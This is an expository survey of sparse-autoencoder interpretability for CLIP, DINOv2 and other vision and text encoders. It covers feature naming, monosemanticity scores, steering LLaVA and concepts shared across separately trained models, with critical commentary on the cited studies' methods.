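For one autoencoder on DINOv2, the average correlation was 0.35 with the best Gemma model, and about zero when the researchers shuffled the captions. On two features, "branches" and "water", Gemma scored 0.66 and 0.88, while people given the same task averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Two features are too few to establish that Gemma describes features better than people do. The captions also lose visual detail, and the most frequent words in Gemma's explanations were rather generic. A low score can therefore come from an unclear feature, a poor caption or a weak language model. Researchers can avoid captions by giving the images directly to newer multimodal models, as they have done for features inside LLaVA.

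### Picking the nearest word

CLIP offers a shortcut because its text encoder places words in the same space as its images. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings and compared each direction $d_i$ with the text embeddings $t_v$ of the 20,000 most frequent English words. The feature's name is the word with the highest cosine similarity:

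$$\text{name}(i) = \arg\max_{v} \cos(d_i, t_v)$$

This naming step needs no images. Some names fit very well. For example, the feature named "asleep" was active on sleeping animals of several species, in datasets the autoencoder was not trained on.

Rao and colleagues chose such examples from the features closest to their names, so they also ran a user study on features with high, intermediate and low similarity to their names. Participants judged whether a feature's top images had something in common and whether the name described it. They rated the features as more consistent than CLIP's own neurons, but features less similar to their names were also less consistent. The naming rule assigns a word to every feature, even one with no recognisable meaning, and a low cosine similarity is the only sign that the word may not fit.

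The names also depend on the vocabulary. Two features were both named "bridge", although one stood for arch bridges and the other for suspension bridges. Adding those two phrases to the vocabulary gave them different names. Removing "bridge" changed their names to "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with prominent bridges of those kinds. Someone who read only these names might wrongly conclude that CLIP had recognised the cities.

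Even so, the named features were useful. A classifier that used them reached 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for a probe on the original embeddings. Rao and colleagues also trained a classifier on pictures in which land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water. Keeping only the bird-related features raised its accuracy on land birds over water from 71.3% to 86.6%, and on water birds over land from 57.5% to 71.3%.

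Naming by nearest word assumes that image and text directions agree. The modality gap might seem to rule this out, but a shift that all words share does no harm. If every text embedding is a common part $m$ plus a part $r_v$ specific to the word, then

$$\cos(d_i, t_v) = \frac{d_i \cdot m + d_i \cdot r_v}{\lVert d_i \rVert} ,$$

and the first term is the same for every word, so it cannot change which word wins. The method does need an image feature for dogs to point towards whatever distinguishes "dog" from other words. If CLIP represents some visual concept in a direction that no word has, the rule will name it after something else.

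### Starting from the words

Another approach is to start with a list of words and find which of them make up an image. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) took their vocabulary from the captions of LAION-400M, an image-text dataset used to train many CLIP models. After removing near-duplicates, they kept the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) contrasts this fixed dictionary with the learned one in Discover-then-Name.

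The text embeddings of the vocabulary are the columns of a matrix $C$. For each image embedding $z$, SpLiCE looks for a short list of non-negative weights $w$ that approximately reproduces it:

$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \lVert Cw - z \rVert^2 + 2\lambda \sum_j w_j$$

Bhalla and colleagues' method balances reconstruction accuracy against sparsity, as a ReLU autoencoder does, but its directions are fixed and a solver finds the weights separately for each image. The weights cannot be negative because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed negative weights, the reconstruction improved slightly, but the concepts matched human captions less well.

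Here the modality gap does matter. Two random images have an average cosine of about 0.3, and so do two random captions, but for an image and an unrelated caption the average is about zero. No sum of text embeddings with positive weights can therefore get close to an image embedding. SpLiCE corrects for this by subtracting the average of each group and rescaling to length 1:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu_{\text{img}}}{\lVert x - \mu_{\text{img}} \rVert}, \qquad c_j = \frac{t_j - \mu_{\text{txt}}}{\lVert t_j - \mu_{\text{txt}} \rVert}$$

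Subtracting each group's average brings the average similarity to about zero, both within each group and between the two. This would happen with almost any two sets of vectors, so it doesn't show that pictures of dogs and the word "dog" differ from their groups' averages in the same direction.

SpLiCE also assumes that the embedding of combined concepts is a weighted sum of their separate embeddings. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and fitted its embedding as a weighted sum of the two pictures' embeddings. On ImageNet the weights were 0.48 and 0.45, close to the 0.5 each of a plain average. But the cosine similarity between the fit and the true embedding was only 0.76, so the sum accounts for about 58% of the embedding's squared length ($0.76^2$). For two captions joined end to end, the cosine similarity was 0.88.

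With 20 to 35 concepts per image, SpLiCE kept much of CLIP's ability to label images correctly. Accuracy fell from 90% to 86% on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, from 67% to 66% on the scenes of SUN397, and from 92% to 83% on VOC 2007. But the reconstructed embeddings were often no closer to the originals than embeddings built from random directions. Bhalla and colleagues infer that SpLiCE captures the meaning of an image and leaves out non-semantic noise.

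The accuracy figures don't show whether the part of an embedding that a reconstruction leaves out is noise or visual information that short phrases don't describe. CLIP chooses a label by comparing the image embedding with text embeddings, so a reconstruction made from text embeddings keeps the part this test uses. Probes are a better check because they can use any direction in the embedding. On CIFAR100, a set of small pictures, a probe trained on CLIP embeddings scored 97% on the original embeddings and 96% on reconstructions from about six concepts. But the classes in CIFAR100 are things with common names. On ImageNet, which includes many animal species, adding the class names to the vocabulary improved accuracy considerably.

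SpLiCE is convenient for examining a dataset because its concepts already have names. In CIFAR100, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman". Bhalla and colleagues then looked through the class's 600 pictures and found at least 70 of women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed. SpLiCE represented the curly-coated retriever, a dog breed missing from its vocabulary, as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog".

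### Fitting all the images together

SpLiCE solves a new problem for every image, so similar images can receive quite different lists of words. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, instead learn one mapping from a large collection of images or videos and apply it to every new one. Their method, GRACE, first computes the cosine between an image and every word in the vocabulary. A small network then reduces the scores of irrelevant words, and a softmax turns the result into weights $w_i$ that sum to 1. The reconstruction is

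$$\tilde z_i = w_i^{\top} C\, Q ,$$

where the rows of $C$ are now the word embeddings and $Q$ is a learned orthogonal matrix. It can rotate or mirror the whole vocabulary to fit the image embeddings better, and it preserves every angle between words.

GRACE trains each reconstructed embedding $\tilde z_i$ to be closer to its original $z_i$ than to any other original embedding, without requiring the two to be equal. The loss also penalises changes in the similarities between images, through the term $\lVert \tilde Z \tilde Z^{\top} - Z Z^{\top} \rVert^2$, where $Z$ and $\tilde Z$ hold the original and reconstructed embeddings of a batch. Two further terms favour short lists of words and similar lists for images in the same category.

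| | SpLiCE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, % (original CLIP: 61.9) | 42.9 | 48.0 |
| Agreement with the original model's ImageNet predictions, % | 51.3 | 60.2 |
| Correlation with human judgements of video similarity, × 100 | 50.9 | 56.3 |
| Concepts a classifier needs to recognise a video's main activity | 633 | 28 |
| Precision of that classifier, % | 86.1 | 73.3 |

The clearest gain is that about 28 concepts are enough to recognise the main activity in a video, such as cooking or sports, though the classifier is less precise than with SpLiCE's 633. SpLiCE's results also matched people's judgements more closely on whether two videos show the same main objects. EXPLAIN-R, a competing method that takes its concepts from a captioning model, reached a higher ImageNet accuracy of 50.8%.

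GRACE still uses the cosine similarity between images and words to determine which concepts are present. The matrix $Q$ can correct a rotation common to the whole vocabulary, but not a mismatch that affects "dog" but not "car". Some of GRACE's labels have the same weakness as "prague" and "lisbon". For example, the strongest concept for ImageNet's rickshaws was "tokyo", and "casio g" was among the strongest for oscilloscopes.

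### The monosemanticity score

A suitable name doesn't guarantee that a feature has only one meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure this without names or labels. Its monosemanticity score is the average similarity between the images that activate a feature, measured with a second image encoder, usually DINOv2.

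For each feature they rescale the activations so that the lowest over the dataset becomes 0 and the highest 1. Let $\tilde a_n$ be the rescaled activation on image $n$, and $s_{nm}$ the cosine between images $n$ and $m$ in the second encoder. The score is

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m} .$$

Suppose the dataset has four images, two of parrots, one of a phone and one of a beach. A sparse feature has activations of 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0 on them, and a neuron has 1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.

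| Pair | Similarity | Weight for the sparse feature | Weight for the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot 1, parrot 2 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Parrot 1, phone | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Parrot 2, phone | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Any pair with the beach | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.68** | **0.21** |

Pach and colleagues scored neurons and features at five depths of a large CLIP image encoder. The best neuron scored 0.01. The best feature in a dictionary no larger than the layer scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the depth and type of autoencoder. The best feature reached 1.00 when the dictionary had 64 times as many features. Results for SigLIP and two other encoders were similar.

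The averages are much lower. In the last layer, the average feature of a BatchTopK dictionary scored 0.12 at the original width, 0.19 at four times the width and 0.13 at 64 times. The perfect scores in the widest dictionaries may also be less impressive than they look. If a feature is active on only two images, its score is the similarity between them, so two nearly identical photographs are enough for a score of 1.

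The neurons' scores are probably weak evidence of what the neurons represent. Pach and colleagues report an average of 0.0135 at every depth, with almost no variation between neurons. A neuron normally takes both positive and negative values, so rescaling puts an ordinary image near the middle of the range, and nearly every pair of images contributes to the score. The score is therefore close to the average similarity of all images, even if the neuron's top images are all parrots. A sparse feature avoids this because it is exactly zero on most images. A fairer comparison would set all but each neuron's strongest activations to zero before scoring. Sparse features still did better in Rao and colleagues' user study, which compared only top images.

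Pach and colleagues tested the score against human judgement with 1,000 pairs of neurons or features. Three annotators saw the top 16 images for each one in a pair and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority agreed with the score in 82.8% of cases, weighting all sizes of score difference equally. Agreement was 56.6% for differences below 0.1 and rose to 100% above 0.8. Two features picked at random from one dictionary typically differ by about 0.2, and agreement at that difference was around 70%. The score can therefore separate very clear features from very mixed ones, but it is unreliable for ranking typical ones.

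An autoencoder with a high average score can also explain less of the variance. When the autoencoder could use only one feature per image, it explained 31% of the variance and the average score was 0.37. With 50 features per image, it explained 75%, but the average score fell to 0.07.

The score also tends to be higher for specific concepts than for general ones. Pach and colleagues trained a nested dictionary on photographs of plants and animals and compared its levels with the biological family tree. The three features in the first level averaged 0.06, and those in the last level, which tended to match narrower groups of species, averaged 0.24. A feature that is active on every animal and nothing else has one meaning, but it scores low because its images look very different from each other.

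### Steering what LLaVA describes

LLaVA uses CLIP as its image encoder, so changing a feature in CLIP's output and reading LLaVA's response tests more directly what the feature stands for. Pach and colleagues trained a dictionary on the patch vectors from layer 22 of CLIP and inserted it between the encoder and the language model. They set one feature to a chosen value on every patch, rebuilt the vectors and passed them to the language model, which they left unchanged. They gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised a feature for pencils, the poem first took on attributes of pencils and eventually became a poem about a pencil.

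In a broader test, each of 100 features was used to steer the model's answers to ten requests, and another language model judged the answers. The results were compared with those from difference-in-means, a standard steering method whose direction is the average activation with a concept minus the average without it.

| Answers that pass, % | Sparse feature | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a concept: it appears | 48.7 | 53.1 |
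| The answer still follows the request | 85.8 | 66.2 |
| Both | 42.4 | 35.8 |
| Removing a concept: it disappears | 64.4 | 64.0 |
| Unrelated content remains | 81.4 | 38.7 |
| Both | 52.5 | 33.3 |

The sparse features were no better at adding or removing the concept itself, but they damaged the rest of the answer much less, as one would expect if each direction carries little besides its own concept.

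In a further test, the researchers steered each of 1,000 features in turn while LLaVA described a white image in one word. They then measured the CLIP similarity between that word and the feature's top images. The similarity averaged 0.259 with steering and 0.212 without. For comparison, photographs paired with their correct class names averaged 0.283, and random pairs averaged 0.185. The increase from steering was therefore about half the gap between random and correct pairs.

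These experiments show that features learned from images alone can control which words a language model writes. None of the features were learned from text, so the experiments do not show whether the word "pencil" in a prompt would use the same direction. A feature's effect can also be broader than the concept in its top images. A feature for golden retrievers could make LLaVA mention any kind of dog, and Pach and colleagues suggest that LLaVA may not make such fine distinctions. Some features had no clear effect on the output.

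### When the tests disagree

The monosemanticity score depends on which second encoder is used to measure similarity between images. When Pach and colleagues used a smaller CLIP model in place of DINOv2, the neurons' average rose from 0.01 to 0.48, while the average for sparse features was around 0.6. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) attributes the difference to how close together an encoder places its embeddings. The average cosine similarity between images was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP-2 (another vision-language model) and 0.07 in DINOv3. CLIP also gave the highest monosemanticity scores and DINOv3 the lowest. A score of 0.5 may therefore be excellent with one encoder and no better than chance with another.

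Their alternative needs no second encoder. It represents each image by the set $B_n$ of features that are more active than their own average, then measures how much those sets overlap among the images that activate a given feature:

$$\text{overlap}(n,m) = \frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cup B_m|}$$

A feature for bird wings would score well because beaks and feathers are usually present too. But a feature for red would score badly if it were active on cars, apples and dresses, even though red is a single concept. Filus and Pokuciński also checked how well each score predicted the loss of accuracy on a class after they deleted the features most important to that class. With four features deleted, the correlation across CLIP dictionaries was 0.86 for their score and 0.65 for the monosemanticity score. For DINOv3, the monosemanticity score was slightly better, at 0.89 to 0.88.

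Chiaburu and colleagues compared the monosemanticity score with their prediction test over 27 combinations of autoencoder, image encoder and dataset, and found no clear correlation. The matching pursuit autoencoder, which picks its features one at a time, had the lowest monosemanticity score in all nine pairings of encoder and dataset and the highest prediction score in six of them. But the other two autoencoders were hardly sparse. On a typical patch, one had about a fifth of its features active and the other about half. The disagreement between the two scores might be smaller for the sparser autoencoders that people normally use.

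Human-drawn outlines of objects make it possible to check features without a second encoder or captions. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) compares the patches where a feature is active with the outline of each labelled class, using the F1 score, which is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two regions' sizes. If a dog covers 50 patches and a feature is active on 40, of which 30 are on the dog, the score is 60/90, or 0.67. A feature that is active only on the dog's ears, five patches in all, scores 10/55, or 0.18, even though its meaning is clear. Outlines are therefore useful for finding features that match a given list of objects, but less useful for judging other features.

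These difficulties are more serious in comparisons of images with text. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports monosemanticity scores of 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text at one layer of a multimodal model, and concludes that single-meaning concepts are harder to learn from images. That may be right, but a difference of this size could also arise if the encoder used to measure similarity gives unrelated texts higher similarity scores than unrelated images.

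## Concepts shared by separately trained models

Every feature described so far came from a dictionary fitted to a single encoder. Another encoder, trained separately on different pictures and for a different purpose, might have learned the same concepts or quite different ones. To find out whether images and text share a concept of dogs, the most informative comparison is between an image encoder and a text encoder that were trained separately. If each has a feature for dogs, and the two features respond to matching pictures and captions, then image and text encoders can learn the same concept without being trained to do so.

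Researchers first looked for shared concepts in single neurons. Dravid and colleagues (2023) searched several vision models for "Rosetta neurons", which are neurons in different models whose activations rise and fall together over the same regions of the same images. They found some shared by models with different architectures and tasks. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) objected that this kind of search starts only after training, takes a lot of computation when there are many models, and provides no way to translate one model's activations into another's. They proposed learning the shared features directly.

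### One code for several image encoders

A universal sparse autoencoder gives each model $i$ its own encoder and its own dictionary $D^{(i)}$, but all the models use one numbered list of features. At each training step the method picks a model at random and encodes its activations $A^{(i)}$ for a batch of images. It then uses that one code to reconstruct the activations of every model on the same images:

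$$Z = \text{TopK}\big(W^{(i)}(A^{(i)} - b^{(i)})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \big\lVert A^{(j)} - Z D^{(j)} \big\rVert_F$$

The step adjusts only the encoder and dictionary of the chosen model. Feature 500 has a different direction in each model because the spaces are unrelated, but if training succeeds, it is active on the same patches in all of them.

Thasarathan and colleagues trained a universal dictionary of 6,144 features on the last-layer patch vectors of DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer (ViT) trained on ImageNet's class labels. They measured reconstruction by $R^2$, the share of variance explained, which is 0 for a method that always predicts the average. Reconstructing each model's vectors from its own code gave an $R^2$ of 0.77 for DINOv2, 0.61 for SigLIP and 0.59 for the ViT. Dictionaries trained on a single model scored somewhat higher, at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7.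 Codes from one model also reconstructed the other models' vectors better than predicting the average would. These cross-model scores are modest, averaging 0.20 for the same three kinds of model according to *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026).

To find out which features the models share, Thasarathan and colleagues count how often each one is active, or "fires", in each model. With $M$ models, and $q_i$ as the share of a feature's firings that occur in model $i$, the firing entropy is

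$$\frac{\sum_i q_i \log (1/q_i)}{\log M} .$$

A feature that fires equally often in all three models scores 1, and one that fires in only one model scores 0. A feature that fires equally often in two models and never in the third scores $\log 2 / \log 3 \approx 0.63$. More than 1,000 features were at the top of the scale, a second group clustered around 0.6, and very few scored below 0.2.

Firing entropy does not measure whether a feature fires on the same patches in each model. A feature could fire on 1,000 patches in each model, with only 100 patches in common, and still score 1. The co-firing proportion measures this overlap as the fraction of a feature's firings in one model at which it also fires in all the others, which is 0.1 in this example. It was between 50% and 80% for roughly the first 100 features in order of energy, and declined gradually after that. Overall it was 27% for DINOv2,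 33% for the ViT and 34% for SigLIP, so for most firings in any one model, the feature did not fire in at least one of the others.

The number of co-firings also correlated with energy, at 0.63 over all features and 0.89 among those with at least 1,000 co-firings. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important concepts are also the most universal. Part of this correlation is automatic, because both quantities grow with how often a feature fires. Their energy is the squared length of a feature's average contribution. If two features are equally strong when they fire and both co-fire 30% of the time, but one fires ten times as often, that one has ten times the co-firings and a hundred times the energy. The decline in co-firing *proportion* as energy decreases is better evidence for their conclusion.

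They also compared each model's part of the universal dictionary with a dictionary trained on that model alone, counting two directions as a match if their cosine was above 0.5. Matches made up 23% of features for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for the ViT, compared with none for random vectors. They suggest from this that universal training finds concepts that separate training may miss. But random vectors are the wrong baseline for that claim, because Fel and colleagues found that two ordinary TopK dictionaries for DINOv2 already differ a good deal when only the random seed changes. Training a second separate dictionary for each model would have shown how much of the mismatch comes from the universal loss. The features that co-fired most had closer matches in the separately trained dictionaries, with average cosines of 0.65 for DINOv2, 0.52 for the ViT and 0.40 for SigLIP.

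Features with low firing entropy belong mainly to one model. Some of DINOv2's features were active on lines converging towards a vanishing point, on views tilted to the left or right, on rising ground in the background, or on the corners and top faces of boxes. DINOv2 learns by comparing different crops of the same picture, which may favour features that represent geometry. SigLIP had a feature for star shapes that was also active on the printed word "star", and another for musical instruments and written notes. SigLIP's training on captions would explain these two features, although the universal dictionary was not trained on activations from a text encoder.

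### Dictionaries trained apart, then compared

In *Explaining How Visual, Textual and Multimodal Encoders Share Concepts* (2025), Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne of the French research institute CEA trained separate dictionaries for 21 encoders, without a shared loss, and looked for matches afterwards. The encoders included the image and text halves of CLIP, SigLIP 2 and DFN (a model of the CLIP type), the image-only DINOv2, ViT and MambaVision, and the text-only BERT and DeBERTa. They ran the image encoders on photographs and the text encoders on the photographs' captions.

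For feature $i$ of model $A$, they find the feature of model $B$ whose activation correlates with it most strongly over the dataset. With that correlation written as $\rho_i$ and the feature's total activation as $S_i$, the sharing indicator is

$$\text{wMPPC}_{A \to B} = \frac{\sum_i S_i\, \rho_i}{\sum_i S_i} .$$

The abbreviation stands for weighted maximum pairwise Pearson correlation. It measures sharing as the tendency of features to be active together on matching pairs. Two dictionaries trained on the same CLIP image encoder scored 0.585, and the score fell to 0.0125 when Cornet and colleagues shuffled the images. Scores for real comparisons should fall between these values. The table gives averages over pairs from ten large encoders.

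| Captioned images and layers compared | Image to image | Image to text | Text to image | Text to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday scenes), all layers | 0.463 | 0.204 | 0.168 | 0.367 |
| COCO, last layer | 0.265 | 0.213 | 0.173 | 0.249 |
| LAION (pictures from the web), last layer | 0.187 | 0.119 | 0.122 | 0.308 |
| Flower species, last layer | 0.377 | 0.133 | 0.166 | 0.281 |

When Cornet and colleagues compared only the models' last layers on COCO, sharing within a modality dropped sharply but sharing between modalities did not, even though each feature had far fewer candidates to match with. They infer that most of what image and text encoders share is in their last layers. In those layers, CLIP's image features matched BERT's features (0.203) nearly as well as they matched those of CLIP's own text encoder (0.220), although BERT was trained without images.

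These scores are far above chance, but a correlation of 0.2 means that one feature accounts for only 4% of the other's variance. The average could hide a few close matches among thousands of poor ones. Cornet and colleagues also recorded the features before the TopK step, so the correlations include inputs on which a feature would be inactive in the sparse code. Oddly, SigLIP 2's two encoders, which were trained together, scored lower (0.153 from image to text and 0.062 from text to image) than DINOv2 and BERT, which were trained separately (0.216 and 0.136). All the autoencoders used the same settings, which may have suited SigLIP 2's text encoder badly.

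A second measure, comparative sharedness, picks out features that one group of models has and another lacks. For a feature of CLIP's image encoder, a group $G$ that should share it and a group $H$ that should not, it is

$$\Delta_i = S_i \Big( \big(\min_{g \in G} \rho_i^{\,g}\big)^2 - \big(\max_{h \in H} \rho_i^{\,h}\big)^2 \Big) .$$

If a feature's correlations are 0.6 and 0.5 with the models in $G$ and its highest correlation with any model in $H$ is 0.3, the bracket is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. Taking the minimum over $G$ and the maximum over $H$ makes the test strict, because one poor match in $G$ or one good match in $H$ lowers the score.

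Cornet and colleagues first looked for CLIP features shared with the image encoders of SigLIP 2 and DFN but not with DINOv2, MambaVision or the ViT. The top 1% (81 of 8,192 features) included features for children of a certain age in particular situations, pets wearing ties or sitting on laptops, rooms of the house, old photographs, and trains of every kind. One feature was active on several species of African animals. Another was active on horses, skis, surfboards and bicycles, which look nothing alike but are all things people ride.

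They then replaced the first group with BERT and DeBERTa, which were given only the captions. The top 81 features again included children, pets, rooms, vehicles and old photographs, and 16 of them were the same as before. Two random selections of that size would share about one. Text encoders therefore share some of the visual features that distinguish CLIP from image-only encoders. However, the overlap is weaker evidence than the comparison with chance suggests, because both rankings use the same weights $S_i$ and penalise matches with the same three encoders.

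Cornet and colleagues attribute these features to CLIP's training on text. That is plausible for an odd grouping like "things one rides", because the pictures are linked by a verb. But CLIP was also trained on different pictures than the three comparison encoders, which could explain the features instead. Training an encoder on CLIP's pictures without their captions would separate the two explanations.

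### What a shared loss can create

Universal training favors shared features. If including a feature in the code reduces a model's squared error by $v$, then with three models, a feature they all have reduces the total error by $3v$, while a feature only the encoded model has reduces it by $v$. Only a limited number of features can be active, so a private feature must reduce its model's error about three times as much as a shared one does to be selected. Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge this selection effect. A dictionary trained this way cannot be used to estimate what fraction of a model's concepts are universal.

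Positive cross-model scores on held-out images are evidence that the models share information. If SigLIP's activations carried no information about DINOv2's, no code computed from SigLIP could reconstruct DINOv2's activations on new images better than their average does. But the loss can make it look as if both models divide the shared information into the same features, even if they don't. For example, one model might represent "dog" and "grass" separately while another has a single direction for dogs on grass. A joint dictionary could use the combined feature for both, and it would look shared even though the first model has no such unit.

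In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) trained one dictionary on DINOv2 and CLIP's image and text encoders, forcing their codes to agree. The method adds up the three encoders' scores for each feature and keeps the same 64 features for all three. A further loss trains each model's code to reconstruct the other models' activations. For each feature, they collected the labels of the 50 images that most activated it in each model and measured how much the labels overlapped between models. The overlap averaged 0.80, compared with 0.22 for a universal sparse autoencoder.

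In SPARC's ablations, joint selection without the cross-reconstruction loss still gave an overlap of 0.73, compared with 0.80 when both were used. The loss with separate selection gave 0.26, and using neither gave 0.17. With neither, nothing links feature 500 in one model to feature 500 in another, so 0.17 is roughly what frequent labels produce by chance. Joint selection accounts for most of the rest, and it lets the image influence which features are active for the caption. A high overlap therefore doesn't show that the text encoder's output would have activated the same features by itself. The best single feature for recognising a labelled object was also slightly less accurate in SPARC than in dictionaries with no alignment.

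Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, distinguish two properties that these methods tend to conflate. *Translation* means that one model's code can reconstruct another model's activations. *Concept consistency* means that features with the same number are active in both codes. They tested several training methods on DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT. They measured each property with a composite score that includes interventions on the features.

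| Training method | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of each model separately | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| With a loss for translation | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| With a loss for differences between codes | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| Universal sparse autoencoder | 0.731 | 0.435 |
| Crosscoder, codes of all models added together | 0.596 | 0.794 |
| Crosscoder, each model's code alone | 0.319 | 0.000 |
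| Coupled autoencoder, 1 in 100 images paired | 0.732 | 0.795 |

Neither good translation nor matching features guaranteed the other. The crosscoder, which adds the codes of all models into one, shows the danger in SPARC's joint selection. Its features looked consistent when every model contributed to the code, but not when each encoder was used alone. The zero in the top row is less informative, because features in separately trained dictionaries are numbered in unrelated orders, and comparing them by number would miss even perfect matches.

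Dhimoila and colleagues' coupled autoencoder combines losses for both properties. In a human study, people saw the top images of a feature in one model and chose between two candidate sets from another. Their odds of picking the right set were 2.75 times as high with well-aligned dictionaries as with dictionaries trained without any alignment. The most direct control for the artefact used artificial data with known factors, some shared by the two sources and some private to one. Training with a translation loss recovered the shared factors without erasing the private ones. This shows that a shared loss does not necessarily create false agreement, at least when the data really do consist of sparse factors.

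Zhu and Luo build the distinction into the dictionary, which has one set of directions for all models and a private set for each. A learned gate divides every feature's activation between the two. For DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT, the shared directions alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.54 and the private ones 0.11. One term of the loss penalises whatever the shared part leaves unexplained, so the ratio doesn't measure how much the models have in common. Zhu and Luo also say that the division is sensitive to how strongly training pushes the gate to choose between the shared and private sets.

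They also froze the shared directions and applied them to CLIP, which was not used in training. The shared directions alone reached an $R^2$ of about 0.5, and adding a new private dictionary for CLIP raised the total to 0.83. Testing on an unseen model is a good idea, but a newly trained linear map first converted CLIP's vectors to suit the dictionary. Crediting the result to shared concepts would require knowing how well the same map does with a dictionary of random directions.

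### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Much of the interest in these comparisons comes from a broader claim that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues for this claim and names it after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. Its main evidence across modalities is that as vision models and language models grow, the distances between items in their representations become more similar.

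They measured this with nearest neighbours. Take a collection of captioned pictures, and for item $i$ find the $k$ closest pictures according to an image encoder, $N_k^a(i)$, and the $k$ closest captions according to a language model, $N_k^b(i)$. The agreement is

$$s_i = \frac{|N_k^a(i) \cap N_k^b(i)|}{k} .$$

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with DINOv2 and a text-only language model. Among the original study's 1,024 items, average agreement at $k = 10$ was 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, agreement fell to 0.008, or less than one shared neighbour for every twelve queries. Pairs of models of the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections.

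In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car, for both the image encoder and the language model. When there are many cars, the image encoder's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. Agreement stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues increased $k$ along with the size of the collection. They conclude that images and text share coarse categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions narrowed the gap only up to 100–250 words.

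By contrast, *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) compares a broad range of vision and language models and reports that they share semantic structure, which reflects even subtle distinctions people make. However, similarity between models can come from their architecture alone. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random weights were more similar to each other than trained ones were, at 0.864 against 0.612 on a standard index. Cornet and colleagues' shuffling test does not address this, because it breaks the link between the inputs but leaves the networks unchanged. Training dictionaries on untrained encoders would test for the effect of architecture.

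A neighbour score summarises the agreement between two models in one number, while features can show which concepts they share. Results from the universal dictionary suggest that image encoders agree most on their most energetic features and differ on features such as perspective. Between images and text, Cornet and colleagues' results are consistent with coarse agreement. Sharing between image encoders rose from 0.265 on everyday scenes to 0.377 on flower species, where only fine differences matter, but sharing from image to text fell from 0.213 to 0.133. They suspect that the captions were poorly matched to the images, which could also cause this drop.

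Feature-level methods also allow a harder test of the hypothesis. If two models learned the same concepts, it might be possible to align their dictionaries from overall statistics, without specifying which inputs match. Dhimoila and colleagues tried this with image encoders, and concept consistency stayed at zero. One matched pair per hundred images was enough to raise it to 0.795. The encoders did share structure, but the statistics used in the test did not identify it without matched pairs.

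The evidence so far concerns how models respond to inputs, whereas *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) examines effects on the output. For each word, it takes the vector inside a model that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word (or, for an image classifier, to predict that class). A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, largely maps one model's vectors onto another's. The researchers then rotated a word's vector from a text-only language model into a vision-language model and added it to some of the image tokens. The vision-language model named a different object, but only in the part of the picture where they had added the vector.

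This result is the strongest evidence here that separately trained models can use a concept in corresponding ways. However, the receiving model contains a language model trained on text, so the intervention does not test a purely visual network. The method also finds each vector through a word or a class label, so it cannot find concepts that have neither, which may include those represented by DINOv2's features for converging lines.

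## What a standard sparse autoencoder finds in a joint image and text space

Unlike DINOv2 and BERT, CLIP's image and text encoders were trained together and place their outputs in one space. A single dictionary can therefore describe both kinds of output, and one would expect many of its features to be active on both images and text.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) strengthened this expectation by reporting neurons in CLIP that respond to pictures and words related to the same concept. One was active on photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him and the word "spider". Another was active on yellow things and the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". In 2005, neuroscientists had described similar neurons in humans, which respond to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name.

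Goh and colleagues examined only CLIP's image encoder, so in every case the word was part of a picture, not a caption passed through the text encoder. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* explains that "responding to text" means reading words that appear in an image. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, lists "an image of the text 'spider'" among the things that activate the Spider-Man neuron. Goh and colleagues mentioned that the two encoders agree, but found this less interesting because they expected it from CLIP's training. Their neurons show that an image encoder can link a thing's appearance to its printed name, but not whether a photograph of a spider and a caption about one have any feature in common.

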